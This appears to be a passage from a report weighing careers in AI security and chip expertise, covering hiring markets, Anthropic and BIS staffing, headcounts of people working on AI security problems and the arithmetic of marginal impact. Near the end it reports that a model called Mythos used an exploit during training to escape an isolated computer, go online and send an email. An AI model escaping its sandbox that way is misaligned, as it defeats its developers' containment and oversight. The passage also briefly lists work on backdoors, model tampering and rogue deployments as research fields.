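Carhart blames universities and boot camps, which used a shortage that barely existed at entry level to sell courses. In Carhart's account, their students then graduated at about the same time. This is one person's view, and it may be skewed because people who are struggling are more likely to seek out a mentor. But employers' answers agree with it. In the SANS survey, 27% said expert roles, for people with at least 15 years' experience, were the hardest to fill, and only 4% said the same of entry-level roles. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer.

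The difference in demand between senior and junior specialists may be growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) covered an analysis of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries by a Cisco-founded group of companies. In the six months to March 2026, adverts with senior titles were up 65% on a year earlier, while those with junior titles were up 5.9%. This may be partly because AI now does some of the work that juniors used to learn on.

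"Entry-level" can be a misleading label for security jobs. Bruce Schneier, the security expert whose doubts 80,000 Hours noted in 2020, quoted an explanation in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage* (2023). Hiring managers tend to assume that candidates for a first security job already have a technical background, so an entry-level job often requires two or three years' work in a related field. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise lists related experience as typical for new analysts.

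Some employers do lack security staff, but mostly because they want experienced specialists or lack the money to hire. Carhart thinks the entry-level shortage is a myth, but also has an unmanageable caseload and would like more trained colleagues.

### Who gains from a shortage

An even more widely repeated figure is 3.5 million unfilled jobs worldwide, from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. The firm gave this figure for both 2021 and 2023, with about 750,000 of the jobs in the United States. In March 2022 Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, warned that there would be 3.5 million unfilled jobs by 2025 if Americans didn't act. According to Bloomberg (2022), she had apparently taken the number from Cybersecurity Ventures.

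Schneier wrote that such numbers had never made sense to him. He quoted Ben Rothke, another security writer, who saw no shortage of generalists, middle managers or "people who claim to be competent CISOs" (chief information security officers). *The big lie of millions of information security jobs*, an article that a member posted on ISC2's own discussion board, argued that nobody has sound data on how many security jobs exist, let alone how many are unfilled.

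Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity Workforce Woes* points out that many of those who repeat the high figures stand to gain from them. ISC2, CompTIA and SANS all sell certificates or training, and a person who hears about half a million open jobs may well pay for a certificate to get one of them. These companies still benefit when the focus shifts from headcount to skills, because they can sell courses to companies whose staff lack skills. Employers gain too, since more applicants make hiring easier and cheaper.

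None of this makes the surveys false. ISC2 publishes its formula and warns readers not to treat the gap as a count of vacancies, and SANS's headline contradicts a claim that had helped its business. But others tend to leave out the warnings when they repeat the numbers.

Career advice for people worried about AI has sometimes overstated the shortage of security specialists. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours republished an interview in which Schneier said there were far more security jobs than people to fill them "at all levels". He had said this by 2020, and by 2025 it was bad guidance for beginners. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review fits the evidence better because it is aimed mainly at people who already have experience.

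### What AI companies can buy

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's security team than about any other company's. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that in 2022 the team was just him and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024, he said, it had a few dozen people and a leader with long experience at Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon. Ladish had left by then, so he was describing the larger team from outside.

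That growth was quick, and large enough to matter by RAND's standard for SL3, which is that security staff should make up 5% of a company. A team of 36 would meet that standard at a company of up to 720 people, and a team of 72 at a company of up to 1,440. But AI companies have also grown quickly, so a security team has to keep growing just to stay at 5%.

Anthropic has continued to recruit security staff. The Stack reported that the company had hired Netflix's former security chief to run the team, with the previous head staying on as deputy, and had openings in areas including incident response and cloud security. In a 2026 advert, *Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, Anthropic offered $405,000 to $485,000 a year for engineers to work on systems such as those that protect model weights. The bottom of that range is more than three times the median pay for American security analysts, and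 about twice the minimum pay of the best-paid tenth.

Applicants need at least eight years' experience in software engineering and deep knowledge of security. Anthropic first published the advert in February 2026 and was still updating it in late August. The advert has no deadline and describes four areas of work, of which each engineer would take on one or two, so Anthropic probably wanted several people and kept the advert up as it hired them. It may instead have been unable to find anyone suitable.

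The salary is stronger evidence of scarcity than the length of the search. A company doesn't offer $405,000 if equally good people will come for $200,000, so engineers who meet these requirements must be scarce. But for a company as rich as Anthropic, scarcity need not mean unfilled jobs. It can hire engineers away from Google, Netflix or a bank, which then has the vacancy instead. That might be good for reducing AI risk, since a bank that loses an engineer probably endangers fewer people than an AI company that lacks one.

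Money helps less with the rarest skills, such as the experience of state-level hacking that RAND wants at SL4. Most people get that experience in an intelligence agency or by defending one of the few companies that states attack constantly. Higher pay moves these people between employers but takes years to produce more of them. OpenAI appears to have recruited from the CIA, as one would expect if AI companies had begun to reach this limit.

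AI companies seem to face a shortage of senior specialists, but how severe it is depends partly on their own choices. Anne Neuberger has complained that their spending on security doesn't match their warnings about AI, which suggests that they could hire more people if they gave security higher priority.

### Open Philanthropy's search

Organisations focused on catastrophic risk can struggle to find suitable security specialists. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to advise the groups it funded, help them put protections in place, and build up a field of specialists who cared about catastrophic risks. It had still not found one when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about the search in June 2019.

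Senior people in the industry told Open Philanthropy that it was a "seller's market". The best candidates could manage large teams at big technology companies, on interesting problems, for six- or seven-figure pay. But most of the other reasons that Zabel and Muehlhauser gave had to do with Open Philanthropy itself:

- The job would bring less prestige in the profession than one at a well-known company, and would do less for a person's later career.
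- It mixed several kinds of work and had no familiar title, which put off cautious candidates.
- Open Philanthropy's staff knew too little about security to judge who was good.
- Whoever took the job might see sensitive information and learn where other organisations were vulnerable, so Open Philanthropy had to trust them unusually far.
- Groups that depended on Open Philanthropy for money might feel obliged to work with its expert even if they had doubts.

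A larger supply of security engineers would have done little about most of these. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought people who already cared about catastrophic risk would find the job more attractive and could advise Open Philanthropy on other candidates. They estimated demand for only about 3 to 15 such people at the time. A shortage this small could exist whether the wider market had too few workers or far too many.

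Karnofsky later called security hiring a "nightmare" and said he had never seen anything like Open Philanthropy's attempt at it. In the interview, which 80,000 Hours republished in 2025, he was answering what he described as the most common objection to promoting security careers. The objection is that alignment needs unusual researchers, but AI companies can just hire the best security experts, since many already exist. Karnofsky said he once asked a security professional to look out for candidates. The person laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that the good people all had exciting, highly paid jobs in which they barely had to work.

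The story explains why a grant-maker failed to hire, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies. Anthropic recruited from the same profession and went from two part-timers to a few dozen staff in about two years. It could offer high pay, a recognisable job and colleagues who understood the work. Karnofsky expected that AI might one day become so important that AI companies could hire all the best people, though he thought that was still far off. Salaries above $400,000 suggest that it is now closer.

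He also argued that a company can't hire a great team and be secure the next day, because good security depends on habits and systems that take years to build. High salaries don't solve that problem. If he is right, specialists who join an AI company before it sees the need for them are more useful than those it hires in a panic later. People motivated by AI risk are the most likely to join early.

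### Senior people who will take the job

In 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI security was short of people "across the board", not only in areas of acute demand such as verification and hardware. It gave no figures for vacancies or applicants, and like Open Philanthropy it wants more people to enter the field. It also told applicants that management experience would be especially useful because the field had far more junior than senior people. That imbalance is hard to reconcile with a shortage across the board, but it closely matches what general employers told SANS.

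These organisations pay less than AI companies. 80,000 Hours says that even non-profits and small companies can match the salaries of other security jobs. The advert from Security Level 5 supports this, since the bottom of its salary range was above the American median for security analysts. But the top was $200,000, so anyone who could get Anthropic's job would earn at least $205,000 a year less in this one. Some people will accept lower pay because they think the work is more important, but an employer that relies on them must hire from a small part of an already small group.

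Governments face the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours names the American CAISI and Britain's AISI among the best-established places to work on AI security, but notes that government jobs pay less than the rest of the field. Some require a security clearance, which excludes most foreigners. Government security jobs in general also lost their reputation for stability. In 2024 ISC2 found that public-sector teams were among the least affected by budget cuts. A year later, 41% of its respondents in government reported cuts, compared with 36% of respondents overall.

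CISA, whose director warned in 2022 of millions of unfilled jobs, lost about a third of its own staff in 2025 as the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce. The agency may well end up short of experienced people, but training more specialists wouldn't solve that problem. The cuts may have helped AI companies recruit, since some of the people who left had spent years dealing with foreign state hackers.

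The evidence therefore suggests that risk-focused organisations lack senior people willing to take badly paid or unusual jobs, more than they lack security workers in general. These employers find it hardest to replace an experienced engineer who cares about AI risk and can live on an ordinary salary. Someone with the same motivation but a new certificate is competing with many others.

Better figures would be easy to collect. Employers in AI safety could report how many qualified people applied for each security job, how long it took to fill, what it paid and how much worse the second choice was. The gap between the first and second choice would be especially useful to know, because a job can attract 50 applicants and still have only one who could do it well.

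### Whether the fallback still works

Training in security has always offered the prospect of a lucrative career, even for people who don't find a job related to catastrophic risk. This is still true for people with experience. The typical analyst is well paid, and the US government expects the occupation to grow much faster than most.

Security skills are a less reliable fallback for beginners than they used to be. Someone who changes careers to study security in 2026 may spend a year looking for a first job, then several more gaining the experience that AI companies ask for. Even among people already in the profession, ISC2's 2025 survey found that 28% had considered changing careers because of the job market and 16% regretted entering the field. ISC2 mostly surveys people who have jobs, so it probably misses many of the most disappointed.

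Software engineers may have an easier way into security. In its advert, Anthropic asks for years of software engineering and deep security knowledge, but not for a career spent entirely in security. While she was responsible for Anthropic's security, Nova DasSarma said that strong software engineers often found machine learning fairly easy to pick up. She also thought infrastructure jobs attracted fewer competitors than general software jobs. A software engineer could move towards security within an existing job, without competing for a job in a security operations centre.

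Employers will only have senior staff to hire later if someone trains beginners now. ISACA, another professional association, asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* where people with five years' experience will come from in five years' time if nobody hires them now. An AI safety organisation that wants senior specialists in 2031 could pay for some of their training by hiring promising juniors and placing them with experienced teams. This would take time from senior people, of whom it already has too few, and would be of little use if the most dangerous period comes sooner.

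## Whether chip specialists are scarce

By a widely quoted estimate, the US chip industry will also be short 67,000 workers by 2030, but many of those workers wouldn't have the skills that AI policy needs. The US agency that controls chip exports has lost experienced staff, largely for reasons that more engineering graduates wouldn't fix. Researchers worried about AI risk may need only a few people with particular knowledge, and outsiders have trouble finding out what that knowledge is.

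### The missing 67,000

*Chipping Away* (2023), which the consultancy Oxford Economics wrote for a trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, projected that the American chip industry would be short of 67,100 technicians, engineers and computer scientists in 2030. About 345,000 people worked in the industry in early 2023, and Oxford Economics expected that number to grow by a third by 2030.

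Oxford Economics did not count vacancies at chip companies. It estimated what share of technical jobs would go unfilled across the whole American economy, then assumed that chip companies would have the same difficulty:

shortfall = (jobs that chip companies need to fill) × (share of such jobs unfilled across the economy)

| | Jobs to fill, 2023–2030 | Share unfilled | Projected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
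| Technicians | 134,300 | 20% | 26,400 |
| Engineers | 69,000 | 39% | 27,300 |
| Computer scientists | 34,500 | 39% | 13,400 |

According to the study, the shortfall equals about 80% of the new technical jobs the industry will create. It is only 28% of all the jobs in the table, which also include replacements for people who leave, so the 80% figure makes the shortfall sound worse than it is.

The 39% shortfall for engineers depends heavily on Oxford Economics' assumption that 38% of the relevant engineering graduates who stay in the country will work as engineers, the same share as among all American workers with engineering degrees. American universities produced about 133,000 graduates a year in the relevant engineering subjects. Oxford Economics subtracted 24,000 foreign graduates who leave the country and applied the 38% to the rest, which left about 41,000 people for 67,000 jobs. If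 half of the remaining graduates became engineers, the unfilled share would fall to about 20%. The 38% covers workers of all ages, including people who have since become managers, so it may be too low for new graduates. Chip companies could also attract more of them by paying more.

The industry's growth matters less to the size of the shortfall, because most hiring replaces people who leave. In the study's slowest-growth scenario, chip companies create fewer than half as many new jobs, but the same method would still give a shortfall of more than 50,000 workers.

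The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) later cited the same projection. Built In's *Billions of Investment in Advanced Chips, but Who Will Build Them?* repeats it alongside a Deloitte estimate that the world will lack more than a million skilled chip workers by 2030. Both figures are forecasts, so they don't show how many jobs chip companies have tried and failed to fill. Built In also reports surging demand for AI chip experts, security architects and the engineers who write the code that specifies a chip's logic. AI policy organisations would like to hire some of the same people.

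### Who has the right skills

Technicians run and repair the machines in chip factories, usually after a certificate or a two-year degree. They might help with a narrow policy question, such as how long a restricted machine would keep working if its maker stopped servicing it. But most of the knowledge 80,000 Hours considers promising belongs to engineers and computer scientists. Its list includes chip design, hardware security, cryptography and distributed computing. It also includes manufacturing, which is useful because about half of the industry's engineers worked in it in 2023.

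AI policy needs very few chip engineers. The chip industry employed about 91,000 engineers in 2023. If one in a thousand moved into AI policy, the field would gain about 90 people, far more than worked on compute governance at the time. A national shortage of engineers therefore affects AI policy mainly by raising the pay that policy employers have to compete with.

Citizenship is a tighter limit for governments, since many national security jobs require a clearance that only citizens can get. Oxford Economics found that over 60% of people earning doctorates in the relevant engineering subjects were foreign. Only about 2,800 a year were citizens or permanent residents, and chip companies, arms manufacturers and universities want to hire them too.

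### Twelve officers abroad

BIS, the export control agency, oversees exports ranging from firearms and fracking equipment to AI chips. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the agency's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs one year at a time.

Very few of these people check exports in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 officers abroad, in ten cities including Beijing, Singapore and Dubai, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). None was based in Malaysia, despite the concerns about Chinese companies' operations there. BIS asked for 18 more officers as part of a $303 million budget. Congress gave it $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

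In July 2026 Kessler, the agency's head, asked Congress for enough money to increase the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The 25 may include funded posts that were still empty, since Kessler's other staffing figures count positions rather than people. Even 65 officers would have to cover every kind of controlled export, so they would spend only part of their time on chips.

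Investigators in the United States are also overloaded. In 2025 each BIS field agent had about 23 cases, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security typically had 6 to 10. Kessler wanted to increase the enforcement division from 299 positions to 669. A Senate committee's draft bill of November 2026 would give BIS $414 million of the $450 million it requested, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

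Most of these jobs are for investigators, but some are for technical experts. In 2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and 33 technical staff who told them whether an item needed an export licence. Investigators rely on that judgement to get warrants and bring charges. BIS asked for 19 more technical staff that year and 38 more the next. These requests suggest that at least one government wants to hire chip experts directly, though 80,000 Hours had doubted that governments would. But the 2025 request was for chemists and biologists as well as engineers, so not all the new staff would know about chips.

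The jobs also differ from the policy work 80,000 Hours has in mind. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest request, says the 38 engineers would serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions. They would probably spend more time explaining to a court why a server needed a licence than working out what new rules should require.

### Experts who left

The division that writes export rules and decides on licences has been losing people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, reported that nearly a fifth of its 218 employees had left, including several engineers, at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. At least 13 senior officials had left or been forced out of their posts, nine of them after a decade or more at BIS. The lawyers Timura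 and Toussaint (2026) also reported in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that longtime officials had left and that BIS was issuing new regulations more slowly.

A newly hired chip engineer can't quickly replace someone who has handled semiconductor licences at BIS for ten years. That person knows which companies have misled the agency before and how exporters will try to get around a new rule, and few jobs outside BIS teach this.

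By both sides' accounts, the departures resulted from a conflict over how to run the agency, so they don't show that the United States has too few chip experts. Bloomberg's sources said the agency's leaders insisted on reviewing nearly every licence themselves, and a Democratic member of Congress accused them of distrusting career staff. A person familiar with the agency's operations replied that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs.

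BIS also didn't always use the expertise it had. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff warned Kessler that a planned rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would be hard to implement. He went ahead in the autumn of 2025. China cited the rule when it restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and the United States soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. The person familiar with the agency's operations disputes this account, including the warning. If the account is accurate, another expert at BIS would have made little difference.

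BIS may not be the best place for chip experts who want to shape export rules, because its staff didn't write the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad.

### Too few experts or too little money

80,000 Hours gives no figures for how much less policy and research jobs pay than chip industry jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Senior Export Compliance Specialist Job in Washington, DC* (2026) offered $143,913 to $187,093, close to what the non-profit Security Level 5 offered for its standards researcher. The bureau's vacancy was not for a chip engineer, but it gives an idea of what the agency pays experienced staff.

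Low pay can look like a shortage of experts. Suppose 50 American engineers could judge whether a location-tracking scheme would catch a competent smuggler, and each earns $300,000 at a chip company. A government agency that offers $180,000 might get no applicants, and higher pay would solve the problem. But if only two engineers had the knowledge and both already worked on important projects, higher pay would just move one of them to a different project, and only training more people would help.

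BIS looks more like the first case. It had 33 technical staff because Congress had funded roughly that many, and Kessler's 38 extra posts would cost $11.7 million. BIS had recently agreed a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment. The government could afford to offer a few dozen engineers much better pay, and would soon learn how many good ones applied. Federal pay scales make this awkward, but they are also set by policy.

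More money might not be enough to keep chip specialists at BIS. An engineer who leaves because political appointees ignore technical advice may not come back for a higher salary. And most of BIS's 23% budget increase in 2026 was for enforcement jobs, so the division that writes the rules gained little.

### Many more experts or only a few

The best evidence about demand outside government comes from researchers Erich Grunewald consulted for the 80,000 Hours review in 2023. They saw a strong need for chip expertise at the time but were less sure it would last another five years. They also couldn't tell whether the field needed many more experts or relatively few.

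These answers are compatible if the field lacks particular kinds of knowledge. Grunewald pointed out that some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk, so a single person who understood one of those aspects could add a lot. Suppose 20 researchers are designing a chip that can prove its location, but none has ever tried to extract a secret key from a chip. They might spend a year on a design that a skilled attacker could break in a week. One hardware security specialist could point out the flaw at the start. A second would catch some mistakes the first missed, but would probably add much less.

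The earlier neglectedness formula treats every extra person as the same small addition to the effort, so it underrates the first specialist and overrates the tenth. It also doesn't show which gap a student should fill. A person who spends six years becoming an expert in chip packaging may find that somebody else has filled the gap, or that packaging no longer matters to the field.

Some gaps may not need a full-time specialist. In a comment on *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from about January 2021, a researcher who forecast hardware trends said it was hard to get hardware experts' time. Most of the experts the researcher reached knew a lot about something specific and near-term but had thought less about the big picture or more speculative kinds of chip. The researcher wanted more people in industry to be available as advisers. An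 engineer at Nvidia who gave a few hours a month could meet much of that need without changing jobs or taking a pay cut.

### A hundred hours of looking

A graduate student in a field close to quantum computing hardware wrote the post. The student saw AI hardware on 80,000 Hours' list of promising careers, spent about 100 hours investigating it, and found possible jobs in many areas, including university research, think tanks, government research agencies, the White House science office, start-ups and forecasting.

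The student at first thought that one more hardware expert would not improve AI forecasts much, because Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had already written a detailed one. The researcher who wanted advisers disagreed. Cotra's forecast used the sale price of chips, which leaves out the cost of electricity, data centres and networking, and it did not account for the chip industry's pessimistic projections about energy use. An expert might fill this kind of gap, but the student had not spotted it after 100 hours of looking.

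The student ended with three plans. The first choice was a research career with spells in government, like that of physicist Jake Taylor, who helped increase the White House's interest in quantum computing. The second was to work only on policy, and the fallback was an ordinary job in quantum computing. To choose between them, the student would take an online course in photonics (computing with light), do an internship and apply for a government science fellowship. Another commenter, a physicist at a defence contractor, warned that quantum computing had little in common with the technologies most likely to run advanced AI, which was a reason not to spend more time on it.

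An electrical engineering undergraduate who asked which career path would help the world most was "pretty uncertain" and not sure that the best one was among the options listed. If forced to bet, the student would have chosen hardware security, because it was relevant to policy and seemed less likely to speed up AI. This is only one person's view, and it predates both the United States' restrictions on chip sales to China and 80,000 Hours' full review of the career. But the guess has held up, since governments that want to verify where chips are or what they are running will need people who can break the chips' security.

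## How many people do this work, and what one more would add

Someone who can break a chip's security adds more if nobody else working on the problem can do it, so the case for either career depends partly on how many people already do the work. Nobody has taken a proper census. The published figures come from four people who worked for organisations that fund or promote these careers. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave the first figure in the table, Grunewald supplied the next two for 80,000 Hours, and Chaver had published the last by mid-February 2026.

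| Date | What the figure measures | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Demand for security experts working on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI | 3 to 15 people | The authors' judgement |
| Mid-2023 | Forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware | 3 to 12 FTEs | Asking people and tallying those Grunewald knew of |
| Mid-2023 | Other work on compute governance | 10 to 20 FTEs | The same |
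| By February 2026 | Contributors to five AI security problems | About 120 people, or 40 to 60 FTEs | Listing organisations and estimating the contributors at each |

The 2019 figure is an estimate of how many experts employers would have hired if they could find them. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. They called it "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. If Chaver is right, the field passed 25 about three years before the ten years were up. By her count, it has also passed 75 people, but not 75 FTEs, because her 120 people gave on average only about two-fifths of their time. The comparison is loose because the forecast also covered jobs in biosecurity.

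Grunewald's two figures add up to 13 to 32 FTEs. They are more than three years old and cover people who did the work directly and were worried about existential risk, but not the staff who ran their organisations. Adding them to Chaver's total would count some people twice, because she includes work on verifying how others use compute, which is part of compute governance.

### Where the 120 people work

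Chaver treats theft and tampering as a single problem, so her five problems fill six rows:

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Tampering with models, for example by poisoning their training data | 30 to 50 |
| Theft of weights and algorithms | 30 to 40 |
| Verifying what others use their compute for | 20 to 30 |
| Getting useful work from AI that might be untrustworthy | 5 to 15 |
| Stopping unauthorised people from misusing models, including stolen ones | 2 to 10 |
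| Detecting and stopping rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without its developer's oversight | 1 to 5 |

The midpoints add up to 119. Nearly two-thirds of these people work on theft or tampering, and perhaps three work on rogue deployments.

Other kinds of AI security have far more people. Chaver estimated that about 200 people work on AI red-teaming, in which testers attack models to find their weaknesses. That is more than work on all five problems combined. She also counted 70 to 80 people testing how well models can hack, 120 to 150 securing AI-written code, and 150 to 200 protecting critical infrastructure. A security engineer who wants to work where few others do therefore has to choose a specific problem within AI security.

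According to the AI Security Forum, which runs conferences on the subject, Chaver was a product manager at start-ups before joining Coefficient Giving, where she helps build up fields like this one. She called her investigation relatively shallow and thought she had probably missed independent and unpublished research. Her figures are probably accurate enough to distinguish a field of 5 people from one of 200, but not one of 30 from one of 50.

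The field has also been growing. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, written by a practitioner with six years in AI security, says the subject sat awkwardly outside mainstream discussions of AI safety in 2020 but had now become "suddenly a major concern". Posts collected under *Information security* on the EA Forum include notices for a boot camp in Singapore in April 2026 and a fellowship in May. In September, Apollo Research was hiring for security and AI control. Some people will have joined the field since Chaver's count.

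### Whom the counts leave out

The largest omission is probably the security staff of AI companies. Anthropic's team alone already had a few dozen people in early 2024, so Chaver's figure of 30 to 40 people working against theft can't include all of them and their counterparts at OpenAI and Google. Yet she calls security work at a frontier company the most direct way to work on these problems.

These staff can protect weights equally well whether or not they worry about human extinction, so they belong in any count of people doing that work. But most of them spend much of their time securing other things, such as laptops, payroll systems and customers' accounts. If a company has 250 security staff who spend a tenth of their time protecting the weights, counting them would add 25 FTEs to Chaver's total for all five problems, increasing it by half.

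Chaver's figure for tampering may also be too low. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a guide to the problems on a shortlist like hers, describes academic research on backdoors as popular and notes that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, encourages it. Her count for rogue deployments is probably closer to complete, because she thought hardly anyone outside AI safety would work on securing computers against rogue AI.

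Estimates for chips depend even more on who is counted. In 2025, America's export control agency had 33 technical staff, more than Grunewald's highest estimate, though they dealt with many products besides chips. That estimate would also have excluded the Nvidia engineers who built the company's location software, unless they did it to reduce existential risk. Counting all of the roughly 91,000 engineers in the American chip industry would make the field look crowded, but almost none of them work on governance. The useful figure would count people whose work bears on the problem, weighted by the time they spend on it, but nobody has published it.

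### One more among 50, or among 600

A common assumption is that each doubling of the people working on a problem brings the same benefit, because the first people to arrive take the most useful tasks. The benefit then grows with the logarithm of the headcount, *N*, and one more person adds

ln(*N* + 1) − ln(*N*) ≈ 1 ÷ *N*

in whatever units measure the benefit. For a field of 50 this comes to about 0.0198, and for a field of 600 to about 0.00167. One more person among 50 therefore adds about twelve times as much as one more among 600.

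Both 50 and 600 could describe the size of the same field, depending on how much of AI companies' security work is counted. Fifty is the middle of Chaver's range in FTEs, and the total is 600 if the companies' security staff contribute another 550. For comparison, RAND's staffing rule for SL3 would give two companies with 5,000 employees each a combined security team of 500, though counting everyone on such teams at full weight would be too generous, for the reasons above. A person deciding whether to join could therefore misjudge the field's size by a factor of twelve, even if they are right about how dangerous AI is.

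By the same arithmetic, a person who joins the three or so people working on rogue deployments would have nearly 60 times the effect of one who joins 200 red-teamers. That figure is unreliable because small errors in the headcount can change it a lot. If a field has five people instead of one, the estimated effect of adding another falls by nearly three-quarters, and if it has none, the formula gives an infinite benefit.

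It also assumes that a doubling achieves as much in one field as in another. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it doesn't require new fundamental science. The prospects for stopping an AI that has escaped look worse. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* cites a study by Michael Vermeer which suggests that the most promising methods would cause a lot of collateral damage. Perhaps few people work on this because there is little they could do, but Chaver thinks it very valuable to break these problems down and research what is feasible. In a year, one competent person could learn a good deal about whether a second person should work on this too.

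### When a defence is useless until it is complete

A thief needs only one way in, which can turn the logarithmic assumption upside down. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. If an attacker could try all of them, and a company blocked each with the same independent probability *p*, the chance of blocking every one would be

*p*^38

With *p* at 50%, the company has practically no chance. Raising it to 90% takes a lot of work and brings the chance to only about 2%, but raising it again to 99% brings the chance to 68%. On these assumptions, the last few people to join the team account for most of the reduction in the risk of theft, and the first few barely reduce it.

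Gaps in a defence matter less in practice than in the calculation above, because no attacker tries every method, criminals can't use some methods at all, and a failed attempt takes time and may expose the attacker. Logarithmic returns are probably a fair assumption for a company trying to keep out criminals. Against the most capable states, where Ladish thinks nothing short of SL5 is enough, returns may be closer to those in the calculation. If so, a company with a fifth of the people it needs should either hire the rest or spend the money on something else.

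A commenter on Ladish and Heim's 2022 post called the idea that anyone could secure advanced AI development an "untested hypothesis", and argued that it was worth testing because many plans for aligning AI would fail if it were false. Early work on SL5 is useful as a test of this idea even if the defence is years from completion, and an engineer who shows that a design can't work saves others from building it.

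Treaty verification has a similar threshold. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* points out that proposals for verifying an international agreement need governing bodies and a lot of hardware that don't yet exist. A register of chips achieves little without inspectors, who in turn need it to tell which chips are missing.

Chaver describes progress as a chain in which researchers propose a solution, engineers make it usable, and companies or regulators adopt it. She found that the research organisations were the most mature of the three groups, although they could still take on more people. Outside the AI companies, there were often no engineers to develop the researchers' proposals. If so, one more engineer who builds prototypes may be worth several more researchers.

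Location verification shows how a policy idea can become a product feature. Chaver credits the think tank IAPS with first promoting the idea publicly. It later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. That is a large effect for a small organisation, though it's hard to say how much later the feature would have come without IAPS, because Congress was also pressing for location checks and Nvidia had its own reasons to answer accusations about smuggling.

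### Who would otherwise do the job

A headcount indicates what one more person would add only if that person increases the total. When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, taking one displaces somebody else.

The earlier example had a runner-up who would have prevented 90% as many break-ins, so the better engineer added only 10%. That assumed that the runner-up could start at once. If the company would have needed another six months to find the runner-up, and whoever took the job would leave at the end of the same three years, the better engineer's share rises to

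1 − 0.9 × (30 ÷ 36) = 0.25

or 25%. Long searches are common for senior posts, so the delay can matter more than the difference in ability. For junior posts, where employers may have a hundred qualified applicants, the delay is close to zero and so, probably, is the difference between the first choice and the second.

An engineer who joins a company that hires every good engineer it can find displaces nobody. The same is true of someone who starts an organisation that nobody else would have started. 80,000 Hours describes security as a crowded market in which very few firms work on AI control or on defending systems against states. Chaver also wants more founders, but warns that what customers will pay for today can be far from SL5. A founder who displaces nobody might still spend five years selling ordinary security products to stay solvent.

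Experienced people do better on nearly all of these measures, both because they work faster and because they know more of the existing techniques. According to 80,000 Hours, much early research on AI control missed useful ideas from sandboxing, a technique that security engineers had developed for related problems. Someone with ten years in the profession could have pointed this out quickly, while someone newly certified might not have known about sandboxing either.

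That may make persuading senior security staff to change jobs a better use of money than training beginners. Chaver's employer pays for such moves, and specialised advisers such as Heron help people make them. The method has worked on a small scale. Ladish said in 2024 that many more people were approaching him and 80,000 Hours about the problem, and that about 100 had turned up at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. But showing interest at a conference takes less commitment than changing jobs, and these people usually have well-paid jobs they like.

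### Years of training against the pace of AI

The Anthropic job described earlier requires eight years' experience, and useful chip expertise also takes years to acquire. AI may not leave that much time. If there is a 15% chance each year that the period when security matters most arrives and passes, the chance that it is still to come is

0.85^2 ≈ 0.72 after two years

0.85^6 ≈ 0.38 after six years

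0.85^8 ≈ 0.27 after eight years

On this basis alone, someone who trains for six years would have to be almost twice as useful as someone who trains for two. The field may also grow in the meantime. If it doubles every two years, 50 people become 100 after two years and 400 after six. Under the logarithmic assumption, one more person would then add half as much after two years as today, and an eighth as much after six. With both effects combined, the person who trains for six years would have to be nearly eight times as useful as the one who trains for two.

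The 15% and the rate of doubling are guesses, and somebody who expects powerful AI to take decades should use much smaller ones. The calculation also counts training as wasted time, although a junior engineer at an AI company does useful work while learning. And it leaves out a reason to prepare for slower progress. If governments agree to slow AI down, they will need people who can verify the agreement, and those people will have years to work on it. A student who starts a degree in hardware security now would be well placed to help verify a treaty in 2033, though they would be too late to help in a crisis in 2028.

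80,000 Hours advises beginners to master one narrow subfield, which suits a short deadline, but it also warns that work in AI security won't always last because the technology changes quickly. A narrower skill is faster to learn but more likely to become obsolete. Someone who specialises in one vendor's monitoring software takes more of this risk than someone who can extract keys from chips, since keys have stayed important through several generations of hardware.

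Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very challenging and didn't know how many people would get through it. They suggested the switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

### Whether AI will do the work

AI may also have taken over the job by the time someone finishes training in 2030. In 2026 models such as Mythos became good at finding flaws in software, one of the profession's most prized skills. According to 80,000 Hours, Mythos also used a "moderately sophisticated" exploit during its training to get out of an isolated computer, then went online and sent an email. Later that year, technical leaders asked the US government in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They said that AI was making it much easier to find flaws in software and write attacks that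 use them.

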